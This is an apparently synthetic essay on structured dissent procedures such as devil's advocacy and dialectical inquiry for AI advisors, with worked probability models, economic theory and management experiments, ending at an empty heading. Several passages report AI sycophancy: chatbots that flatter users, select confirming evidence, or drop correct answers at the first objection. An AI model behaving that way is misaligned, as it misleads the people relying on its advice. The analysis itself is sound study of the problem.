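# Structured Dissent Protocols for AI Advisors in High-Stakes Decisions

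## What structured dissent is and what AI assistants do now

Structured dissent is a procedure that requires someone to argue against a favoured option, whether or not they believe the objections. The Catholic Church, corporate planners and intelligence agencies have all tried versions of it for roughly the same reason, which is that people who agree early tend to stop looking for ways they could be wrong. People now also take policy, medical and strategic questions to AI advisors, which are AI systems that recommend or evaluate options but leave the decision to a person or group. Developers decide, deliberately or by default, whether an AI advisor argues against its user's plan every time, only under certain conditions, or only when the user asks.

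### One decision and three kinds of answer

In an invented case, a new strain of influenza is spreading, and a health ministry has until Friday to decide whether to close the country's schools for four weeks. An official describes the plan to an AI assistant, mentions that the minister leans towards closing them, and asks for an assessment.

An ordinary answer would look like a competent briefing note. The assistant would explain that closing schools early can slow an outbreak, then recommend that the ministry arrange childcare for hospital staff and meals for poorer pupils, and review the closure after two weeks. It would mention the risks only as items to manage within the plan, and a minister who read the note would probably be more confident than before.

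In a devil's advocate answer, the assistant argues against the plan and leaves the minister to work out what to do about the objections. It might ask whether the ministry knows how much of this strain's spread happens in classrooms, and argue that teenagers with nothing to do will meet somewhere else. It might add that many nurses have young children and will miss shifts, so the closure could take staff out of hospitals when admissions peak. Another objection is that the plan names no condition for reopening, so "four weeks" is a guess.

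A dialectical answer starts from the assumptions under the plan, reverses them, and builds a rival plan on the reversed set.

| The closure plan assumes | The counter-plan assumes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Children drive the spread | Working-age adults drive it | Case counts by age; household tracing |
| Closure keeps children apart | Children mix outside school anyway | Contact surveys from school holidays |
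| Hospitals can absorb absent parents | Staff absence is the tightest constraint | Rosters; share of staff with young children |

If the counter-plan's assumptions hold, the sensible policy is to keep schools open, pay people to stay home when they are ill, and close individual schools when they have outbreaks. The assistant argues for this policy as strongly as for the closure and leaves the minister to judge which assumptions seem more plausible.

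### The procedures step by step

In devil's advocacy, a person or system has the job of criticising the favoured plan without having to offer another. A common laboratory version splits a group in two:

1. One half writes down a recommendation, with the assumptions and data behind it.
2. That half presents the document to the other half.
3. The other half looks for everything wrong with it and sets out the reasons for rejecting it.
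4. The first half revises and presents again, and the two repeat this until both can accept the result.
5. The group writes down the final recommendation and the assumptions that survived.

Dialectical inquiry asks more of the opposing side, which has to produce a full counter-plan on opposite assumptions:

1. One half writes down a recommendation and its assumptions, as before.
2. The other half writes down plausible assumptions that contradict them.
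3. From those it builds a complete counter-plan, using the same data where it can.
4. The two halves debate both plans.
5. Together they settle which assumptions they still believe and draw up a final plan from these. It may match neither of the originals.

Researchers usually compare both techniques with the consensus method, in which a group discusses freely and reaches agreement with no assigned opposition. Experimenters often add rules against settling the matter by a vote or giving way merely to keep the peace, which makes the method a stronger comparison than groups that seek agreement with no procedure at all. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, lists the usual problems of groups without a procedure as unequal participation, too few alternatives before the final choice, and too little critical examination of ideas.

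The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, draws out objections by having people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why.

1. The team learns the plan in detail.
2. The leader announces that, some time in the future, the plan has failed badly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure.
4. Going round the table, each person reads out one reason at a time until the list is complete.
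5. The plan's owner goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Everyone on the team, including the plan's owner, writes down their worries before anyone speaks. This way, nobody has to play the opponent, and a junior member's worry reaches the list before a senior colleague can dismiss it.

An AI system could fill almost any of these roles. It could act as the critic in a devil's advocacy pair, write the counter-plan, or add its own list to a premortem. It could also play both sides by itself, which no human procedure was designed for.

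### Where the techniques come from

The term "devil's advocate" comes from a church office, the promoter of the faith, which Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century. Its holder documented every possible argument against a candidate for beatification or sainthood. He had to do this whether or not he thought the candidate unworthy, and later users of the role borrowed this feature.

The management version dates from 1969, when Richard Mason proposed a dialectical approach to strategic planning. Planners at the time typically gave executives a single expert recommendation, which they could accept or reject without seeing its assumptions. Mason considered devil's advocacy as a remedy but found it too negative, since a critic can show what is wrong with a plan without offering an alternative. He preferred a counter-plan built from the same data, arguing that two coherent readings of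 the same facts would reveal the assumptions. Fjermestad describes the purpose as exposing management's underlying assumptions and pushing managers towards a broader view of the problem, and counts 52 studies of these techniques in the fifty years that followed. The ordinary AI answer in the school case is close to the single expert recommendation that Mason objected to.

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, came to the subject from foreign policy. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) Janis examined decisions such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and argued that close-knit groups of advisers can come to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for assent, and lean on anyone who speaks up. Janis recommended nine remedies:

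- The leader asks every member to act as a critical evaluator.
- The leader holds back any personal preference at the start.
- Separate groups under different leaders work on the same question.
- The main group splits into subgroups from time to time and then compares results.
- Members try the plan out on trusted colleagues in their own departments.
- Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members.
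- At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group weighs alternatives.
- Where a rival state is involved, the group spends real time on its warning signals and possible intentions.
- After a preliminary agreement, the group holds a "second chance" meeting for remaining doubts.

Devil's advocacy is one of the nine items, and most of the others change what the leader does or who takes part. The advice that leaders hold back their preference also applies when consulting an AI. In the school case, the official told the assistant what the minister wanted before asking for an assessment.

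### Four terms for what goes wrong and right

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can find the best option only by pooling facts they hold separately. In the ministry, one official may have the case counts by age, another the hospital rosters, and a third the number of children who depend on school meals. Each, working alone, might favour closure.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice when their own judgement would have been right. A minister would show automation bias by dropping sound doubts about closure after reading the assistant's note. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A dissent procedure can fail to stop people following wrong advice, and it can also cause them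 to reject right advice, because an objection can lead people to abandon a good plan as well as a bad one.

### Four defaults for an AI advisor

An *always-on* advisor objects to every proposal, so the official gets a case against closing the schools and also one against the date of the press conference.

A *triggered* advisor objects when set conditions hold. It might object when the decision is hard to reverse or affects many people, when the user stated a preference before looking at the evidence, or when the system's own estimate is close to even. School closure would meet most of these conditions, and the press conference would meet none. This approach is difficult because somebody has to write the conditions down and the system has to recognise them in a real conversation.

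An *on-request* advisor gives objections only when the user asks for them, so users who don't want objections don't have to read them. But users may not think to ask, and a minister who already feels sure has little reason to.

In the *internal* default, several AI systems, or several copies of one, debate the question and show the user only the result. The minister can't inspect the debate behind the recommendation, or notice that it depended on, say, a wrong figure for nurses with children.

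### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and issued the current edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these, honesty and human agency, bear directly on disagreement. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under honesty, the model should not shape its answers to please the listener. The model should be objective by default, though it may argue for one side if a user asks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand,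 choose and act for themselves.

These two values can conflict when a user is about to make a mistake. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance for that case. According to OpenAI, a model that optimises for immediate approval fails users where they most need help, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, and it can raise these "when appropriate". It should not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz paraphrases this more bluntly as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them go ahead.

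The meaning of that passage depends heavily on how "when appropriate" is interpreted. Worked examples might have clarified the phrase, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and so don't show how to handle hard cases.

Earlier OpenAI documents give a better idea of which objections the company wants its models to raise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) classes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so a model should not drift towards the user's view because of the mood of a conversation. In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then provides the plan. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation opens with ethical questions the user should answer first. A model may therefore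 point out practical difficulties but should not raise a moral challenge unless asked. In the school case, that would seem to allow a remark about nurses' childcare but discourage a lecture on children's right to education, though a minister might well regard that right as part of the decision.

For legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since replaced) told the assistant to give users information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In its sample answer to someone thinking of buying a stock, the assistant doesn't recommend for or against buying but offers to make "a bull and bear case" if the user would like one, which is close to dialectical inquiry.

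Anthropic released its counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. It holds Claude models to roughly the standard of a conscientious professional. Claude should give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, flag a course of action that seems mistaken, and then respect the decision of the person in charge. On contested political questions, it should by default offer balanced information and not volunteer a view. Anthropic also exempts "performative assertions" from its honesty rules, and Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, cites playing devil's advocate as an example. An assigned objection is therefore not a lie if both sides know it is assigned. Attacking every plan without announcing the role would fit the honesty rules less easily, since the user could mistake the objections for Claude's actual assessment.

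Neither company requires opposition by default. Their defaults fall between triggered and on-request dissent. The assistant should speak up if something looks wrong and argue the other side if the user wants it, without taking over the decision. Both companies also allow more opposition than this, so a ministry that wanted a standing devil's advocate could write one into its own instructions.

Under the companies' rules, a model objects only if it judges that a plan has a fault. A sycophantic model finds fewer faults in plans its user likes, so the safeguard depends on the same judgement it is supposed to correct. Structured dissent requires an objection regardless, as when the promoter of the faith had to argue against a candidate for sainthood even if no objections came to mind.

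AI assistants also don't fully follow these rules in practice. OpenAI has scored its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec, and said in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct climate answers from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. An advisor that gives in this quickly would be a poor devil's advocate even if it were assigned the role.

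Some users have the opposite complaint. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add small disagreements and qualifications that have little to do with whether the claim is true, and suspects this is a side effect of efforts to reduce sycophancy. This is one person's impression, but it illustrates a real problem with dissent by default. If an assistant objects to everything, the minister learns nothing about the closure plan from the fact that it objected, and has to read the objection and judge its content before Friday.

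## Theory of when built-in opposition helps and when it harms

An objection can inform a minister through its content and through the mere fact that the advisor objected. How much the minister learns from that fact depends on how selectively the advisor objects. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans reaching the minister are bad. An always-on advisor objects to all 100, so an objection leaves the chance that a plan is bad at 20%. A more selective advisor objects to 80% of the bad plans and 20% of the sound ones, or 16 of each, so an objection raises the chance to 50%. This advisor stays silent on the other 68 plans, only 4 of which are bad, so its silence lowers the chance to about 6%.

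Bayes' rule gives the general form. If $b$ is the share of plans that are bad, $t$ the share of bad plans that draw an objection, and $f$ the share of sound plans that draw one, then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

An assistant that always objects has $t = f = 1$, so the formula reduces to $b$. Approval from an assistant that approves of everything also leaves the estimate at $b$, so constant opposition is as uninformative as complete sycophancy.

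The formula also affects the choice of trigger. An advisor that objects to every hard-to-reverse decision does so whether or not the plan is good, so the fact that it objects is not evidence against the plan. An objection is evidence only when the trigger is tied to doubts about the plan, such as the system's own estimate being close to even. There may still be good reasons to trigger on stakes, but they depend on the content of the objection.

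An objection can be informative even when the advisor is required to object. If the advisor points out that many nurses have young children, the minister can check this against hospital rosters. Suppose 20% of plans are bad, and an advisor that always objects searches hard every time and finds a strong objection to 70% of bad plans and 10% of sound ones. A minister who can tell strong objections from weak ones should put the chance of a bad plan at 64% after a strong objection and 8% after a weak one. A weak objection is therefore mild evidence for the plan, provided the advisor searched hard.

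This depends on how well the reader can tell strong objections from weak ones. If well-written but weak objections look strong to the minister for 60% of sound plans, a strong-looking objection raises the estimate only from 20% to 23%. Language models write fluently even when their objections are weak, so a minister in a hurry could easily end up closer to 23% than to 64%.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user

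Even true and relevant content can mislead if the advisor selects it with the user's view in mind. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to a user who reasons perfectly but talks to an assistant that does this. The user starts with some evidence $d_0$, settles on a hypothesis $h^*$, tells the assistant, and receives a new piece of evidence $d_1$. The user then updates by Bayes' rule:

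$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

The user's new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is proportional to their old belief multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if $h$ were true. An unbiased assistant ignores the user's hypothesis $h^*$ and draws its evidence from the world, so after enough rounds the user's belief settles on whichever hypothesis best predicts real data. A sycophantic assistant draws its evidence from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution we would expect if the user were right. The user still applies the same rule, and their only mistake is assuming that the evidence came from the world.

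Averaged over many users, this evidence changes nothing. If users state hypotheses in proportion to how plausible $d_0$ makes them, then a given $d_1$ turns up across the whole population with probability

$$\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h^* \mid d_0)$$

This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the average belief after the conversation equals $p(h \mid d_0)$, the belief before it. But each user keeps receiving evidence that fits $h^*$ and becomes steadily more certain of it. For example, suppose 100 health ministries have the same early data, which make it 70% likely that children drive the spread of the influenza. Seventy ministries tell their assistants that children drive it, and 30 say that adults do. After long conversations, the split is still 70 to 30, but every ministry is now certain of its view.

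The cancellation is exact only if users state hypotheses in those proportions. If all 100 ministries named the leading hypothesis, the average belief would move towards it, whether or not it was true.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a more aggressive kind of flattery, in which the chatbot picks whichever reply will most raise the user's belief in the stated hypothesis, whether or not the reply is true. Sometimes a true reply is enough, so a rule against false statements would leave some of the bias in place. The paper also extends the model to users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic. They have to infer from the same replies both what is true and how far to trust the replies, which is much harder than inferring either alone.

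Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to discover the rule. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and then try only examples that fit the guess. In this version the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants, recruited online, played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot had different hidden instructions for each of five groups of participants.

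| Group | What the chatbot did | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Showed sequences that obeyed the rule and broke the player's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the player's thinking, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Showed sequences that fitted both the rule and the hypothesis | 8.4% |
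| Default | Ran the game with no instruction about sequences | 5.9% |

Players with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those with the chatbot instructed to confirm. Their confidence also rose, by 5.4 points on average, compared with 9.5 points in the confirming group. Confidence fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and by 56.8 in the random group. Most players in the random group still failed to find the rule, but by the end they seemed to know they hadn't.

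The disconfirming row is the most relevant to structured dissent because that chatbot always objected. It beat the default chatbot by 8.2 points, which barely passed a one-sided test (p = .043), and the disconfirming group's lead over the confirming group could easily be chance. Random evidence did about twice as well as opposed evidence. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison, and the random group lost the most players before the final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group).

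The gap probably arose because the disconfirming chatbot still chose its examples based on the player's guess. To someone who guessed "increases by two" it might show 2-8-14, which refutes that guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, so the player may guess another rule of the same kind. A random triple such as 40-6-18 would show that the rule requires neither rising numbers nor equal steps. An advisor that argues the opposite of the user's view also selects its evidence based on that view. In the school case, a ministry might learn more from a fair sample of what happened in past closures than from the best available case against closing.

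The game was also unusually favorable to objectors. The chatbot had the rule and showed only examples that fit it, whereas an advisor on school closures doesn't have the correct answer. Most people's first guess at the puzzle is wrong, so an objector had few right answers to spoil. If a player had already guessed "all even", no sequence could both obey the rule and contradict that guess.

### When changing minds pays

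Real decision makers are often right to begin with, and then an objector can do damage. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that are right before anyone objects. The rescue rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong decisions that dissent turns right, and the harm rate $h$ (no longer a hypothesis) is the share of initially right decisions that dissent turns wrong. After the dissent, the share of right decisions is

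$$p(1-h) + (1-p)r$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the net change, $r(1-p) - hp$. This is positive only when

$$p < \frac{r}{r+h}$$

With a rescue rate of 0.3 and a harm rate of 0.1 the threshold is 75%. A dissent procedure that is three times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to break a right one still makes a good team worse:

| Right beforehand, per 100 decisions | Rescued | Harmed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
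| 50 | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| 70 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

Equivalently, $r/h$ has to exceed the odds that the decision was right. For a specialist who is right 95% of the time, those odds are 19 to 1, so a critic would need to be 19 times as likely to rescue a wrong decision as to harm a right one just to break even.

Repeating the exercise doesn't help a strong team either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same algebra to describe a language model that repeatedly revises its own answer. If the chances of fixing a wrong answer and of keeping a right one stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges on $r/(r+h)$, in the notation used here. With the numbers above, a team that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then 80%, then 78%, approaching 75%, while a team that starts at 50% climbs towards the same figure. Constant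 rates are plausible for a model that sees only its latest answer each time. But people remember the previous round, so a committee hearing the same objection twice would probably respond differently the second time.

Objecting selectively raises the threshold considerably. Suppose people respond to any objection by correcting a wrong decision 30% of the time and abandoning a right one 10% of the time. The selective advisor described at the start of this section objects to 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. Its effective rescue rate is then 0.24 and its effective harm rate 0.02, so the threshold rises from 75% to 92%. In a ministry where 80% of plans are sound, the always-on advisor would lower accuracy by 2 points, while the selective one would raise it by about 3. This is the best theoretical argument for triggered dissent, but it depends on a system that can tell bad plans from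 sound ones at roughly those rates.

The formula counts every error equally, but ministries don't. If stopping a bad plan is worth $G$ and losing a good one does harm $C$, dissent is worthwhile when $r(1-p)G > hpC$. For the team that is right 90% of the time, $G$ must be more than three times $C$. Dissent over a plan that could kill people might easily meet that condition if the alternative is a short delay. In an outbreak, though, delay may do the greater harm, and the objector's time counts too. The values of $r$ and $h$ have to be measured.

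### Who goes looking for the objections

We have so far taken the objections as given, but someone has to find them. Economists have studied for forty years when a decision maker benefits more from advisers who disagree. Their answers depend heavily on what the advisers want and whether they can lie.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that advisers can hide facts but can't fake them. A decision maker who understands the subject and the advisers' motives may then need no opposition. If an official who wants the schools closed produces no figures on infections by age, a shrewd minister infers that the figures don't support closure, while a less shrewd one learns only what advisers disclose. Competition between advisers is not always enough to protect the less shrewd minister, but if their interests are opposed strongly enough, each has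 reason to disclose what the other hides, and the minister needs less knowledge and suspicion. This favours opposition for novices more than for experts, as the break-even formula does for a different reason.

In that model the advisers already have their information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks how to get people to gather it, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out that paper's model and extends it. Suppose a ministry can tighten its rules on school attendance, loosen them or leave them alone. There may be good evidence for tightening, for loosening, for both or for neither, and searching on either side takes effort. The ministry can't write a contract that pays for effort or for the quality of evidence, so it can base pay only on the decision it makes.

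This makes it hard to employ one investigator for both sides. An investigator who has found evidence for tightening has every reason to stop, because evidence for loosening would cancel it and return the ministry to the existing rules, exactly as if the investigator had found nothing. Paying for the status quo instead would reward idleness. Two advocates solve the problem, each earning a reward only if the decision goes their way. If a search costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$, the smallest sufficient reward is

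$$\frac{K}{x(1-x)}$$

because an advocate wins only when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails. With $x$ at one half, each advocate wins a quarter of the time and needs a prize of $4K$.

Beniers and colleagues add that it can be cheaper for the advocates to work in turn. If one side has made its case, the ministry can pay the other for evidence that brings the decision back to the status quo, which is very nearly what a devil's advocate does. This saves money but makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

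Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) drops the assumption that advisers can't lie. Its experts know the truth but have their own biases and can say anything. A second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. One statement from each isn't enough to reveal everything they know, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can be. This result is similar in spirit to the idea of overseeing AI systems by having them debate.

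All these advisers oppose each other because they want different things. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but holds a different opinion about the facts. The decision maker picks a number $a$, the truth is $\omega$, and both lose $(a-\omega)^2$. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and can withhold findings but can't alter them.

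Disagreement makes the adviser work harder to find evidence, for two reasons. An adviser who thinks the minister is mistaken expects evidence to change the minister's mind, and so has more reason to look for it. And a minister who knows the adviser's opinion will treat silence as a sign that the adviser is hiding something inconvenient, so the adviser wants to have something to show. But the adviser does hide inconvenient evidence, and hides more of it as the disagreement widens. Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker who can choose any adviser should choose one who disagrees at least a little, because a small disagreement leads the adviser to withhold almost no additional evidence but still appreciably increases effort. The same doesn't hold for a small difference in goals. If effort is fixed, a like-minded adviser does at least as well and usually better.

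Evans and Reiche, in *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare contrarian advisers, whose goals lean against the decision maker's initial inclination, with conformist advisers, whose goals lean towards it. If the adviser knows everything or can easily learn fine detail, the contrarian is better when the truth probably lies near one of two extremes, and the conformist is better when it probably lies somewhere in the middle (for symmetric distributions). The contrarian is also better when only coarse information is available, because it gathers more of it, and when the decision maker can verify the evidence, because it has less reason to hide the unfavourable part. School closure as the minister framed it, open or shut for four weeks, looks like a choice between extremes. A choice among thirty possible closing dates would look more like the case where the truth lies in the middle.

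### When both advocates are copies of one model

The easiest way to build an adversarial pair from AI is to run one model twice with opposite instructions, but this setup violates several of the economists' assumptions.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | With two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers search only if the outcome rewards them | Dewatripont and Tirole; Che and Kartik | An instruction sets the effort, and neither copy gains if its side wins |
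| Advisers can hide evidence but can't fake it | Milgrom and Roberts; Dewatripont and Tirole; Che and Kartik | Either copy can invent a figure, unless someone checks the sources |
| Advisers want different outcomes | Milgrom and Roberts; Krishna and Morgan | The roles differ, but training gave both copies the same leanings |
| The adviser actually holds another opinion | Che and Kartik | Both copies start from the same beliefs |
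| Success on one side doesn't depend on success on the other | Dewatripont and Tirole | Both copies tend to miss the same things |

If a model will search both sides because somebody told it to, Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for hiring two advocates disappears, and one copy could write both briefs. But training may bring the reward problem back in another form. A model that learned from people's approval learned partly from whether they liked its conclusions, which is close to paying an advocate according to the decision reached. If both copies still lean towards the user despite their assigned roles, Krishna and Morgan's result for experts with the same bias applies, and the second copy adds nothing.

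Only the last row of the table is backed by measurements. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports how often AI forecasters from four model families went wrong on the same questions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for two different models, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Ten copies of a model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. The usual formula for such figures, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $N$ is the number of forecasters and $\rho$ is the correlation, gives about 1.2 for a pair of copies. A market of ten honest copies got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy.

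When the experimenters told some copies to bet against the truth, their errors correlated negatively with those of the honest copies, at −0.33. But the instructions gave them no new information. Similarly, assigning a copy the role of advocate changes which side it argues but doesn't bring facts that neither copy knows into the debate.

Using another company's model as the second advocate helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the size and direction of their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. Although the three models are clearly far from independent, these figures probably overstate their shared blind spots, because some of the correlation is due to chance. If three forecasters each give an event a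 30% chance and it happens, all three will be wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

The theory suggests varying what the advocates know as well as what they argue. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024), a leader may do well to accept a more biased adviser whose information is more precise or more independent of the leader's own. A second copy of the same AI adviser working from the same briefing offers neither advantage. A ministry could recover some of the benefit by giving one copy the hospital rosters and the other the case counts by age, so that each has information the other lacks, though both would still tend to interpret their files in the same way.

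## Experiments on devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and premortems

Researchers have run experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since the 1970s, but they generally didn't measure rescue or harm rates. They gave people a business problem, scored their work, and compared the average scores. The results are reasonable evidence of whether the procedures improve a group's written analysis, but much weaker evidence of whether they improve its decisions.

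### Three procedures and one business case

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. They put MBA students into small groups, and each group used devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or the consensus method to analyse a written business case and produce recommendations, along with the assumptions behind them. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions, and the students reported how they felt about their group and its decision.

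| Procedure | Recommendations | Assumptions | Members' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | Better than consensus | Best of the three | Less satisfied than consensus groups |
| Devil's advocacy | Better than consensus | Better than consensus, worse than dialectical inquiry | Less satisfied than consensus groups |
| Consensus | Worst of the three | Worst of the three | Most satisfied, and readiest to accept the decision and work together again |

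The dialectical inquiry groups ended up with the best assumptions, as you would expect from a method that works directly on them. But their recommendations weren't reliably better than those of the devil's advocacy groups. In the school case, a counter-plan might make the minister notice that the closure plan assumes children drive the spread, yet the final policy might be no better than if someone had just attacked the plan.

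One possible reason for the advantage over consensus is that conflict makes better use of group members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, tested this by comparing each group's work with that of its individual members. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups both outperformed their average member on recommendations and assumptions. The dialectical inquiry groups also outperformed their best member on both, and the devil's advocacy groups outperformed theirs on recommendations. The consensus groups showed no reliable gain even over their average member.

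One concern about these experiments is that the participants were students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, therefore had fast-advancing middle managers with strategic planning duties use the procedures more than once in a laboratory study. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus. The researchers found no differences between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, so the advantage on assumptions found in 1986 may have been peculiar to that experiment.

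Managers in the conflict groups reported re-examining their assumptions and recommendations more than managers in the consensus groups did, but they accepted the final decision less. That is a problem if the same people have to carry the decision out. Some of this reluctance may be healthy, because people who have just heard the case against a plan ought to be less sure of it. A questionnaire about acceptance can't easily distinguish such doubt from resentment at having lost an argument.

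As the managers gained experience with the three approaches, they made better decisions, questioned their assumptions more, reacted better to the process and finished sooner. An experiment that tests a procedure once on people who have never used it probably understates how well the procedure can work, but this is also true of the consensus method.

### Disputes over the baseline and the task

The two usual baselines for structured dissent are consensus, in which a group of colleagues talks freely, and the expert approach, the single uncriticised recommendation that Mason objected to. Many of the early experiments used the expert approach. It is the more useful comparison for AI advisors because it is closer to an ordinary chatbot answer. But a procedure might easily improve on uncriticised advice and still do no better than consensus.

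By the late 1980s researchers disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry worked better, and about how to interpret the existing experiments. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the disputed studies statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. Such disagreements can arise without a mistake on either side because a meta-analysis averages the sizes of the differences. Several small experiments that each fall short of statistical significance can together give a reliable result that a reviewer reading them one at a time may miss.

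Schwenk's second meta-analysis, published in 1990, compared both techniques with uncriticised expert advice. Devil's advocacy did reliably better than the advice alone, but the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Valacich and Schwenk (1995) later summarised the literature more favourably in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both techniques improve on expert advice.

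Some of the disagreement came from the tasks. Much of the early work used a prediction exercise called multiple-cue probability learning. A participant sees several numbers, predicts another that depends on them, learns the right answer, and goes on to the next case. A health version might give an official the share of cases among children, the week of the year and the number of staff off sick, and ask for a prediction of next week's hospital admissions. The experimenter fixes the relationship in advance and adds some noise, and can therefore score every prediction exactly.

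That precision is an advantage over judges' ratings. But a participant who predicts admissions from three numbers doesn't have to define the problem or decide which options to consider, which are the steps dialectical inquiry was supposed to improve. A critic or a counter-plan can help only by changing how much weight the participant gives each number.

Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, reported results suggesting that the order in which participants saw the material might affect their performance. If people give extra weight to whatever they read last, a counter-plan that always follows the plan benefits from its position as well as its content. The two researchers concluded that order effects, together with earlier inconsistent findings, cast serious doubt on how experimenters had implemented the two methods. The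 designers of an AI advisor that writes both a plan and a counter-plan would face the same problem, because one has to come first.

In some experiments participants read a finished critique or counter-plan, and in others they wrote it themselves and defended it against colleagues. Fjermestad found that this difference affected the results. The studies of 1986 and 1989 were of the second type, with half the group having to invent the objections. A minister reading an assistant's objections is in a position much closer to that of participants who read a finished critique, so the most favourable group results are an uncertain guide to what an AI devil's advocate would achieve.

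Fjermestad's review also found that case studies and field studies in organisations favour dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The field studies mostly involved practising managers with a leader in charge, and the experiments mostly involved students without one. Dialectical inquiry may need experienced people and somebody with the authority to make them finish it. But some of the favourable evidence from organisations comes from Mason, who invented the method, and companies that try a new planning technique usually have no control group using the old one. The experiments therefore seem the better guide to whether the procedure itself caused the improvement.

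*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on the techniques that American intelligence analysts use, also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. Its review went beyond management research and drew on a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. It concludes that conflict tends to improve analysis, but that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against one's view. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the conclusion about weighing evidence but did not confirm the one about conflict.

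### Groups and tasks that change the result

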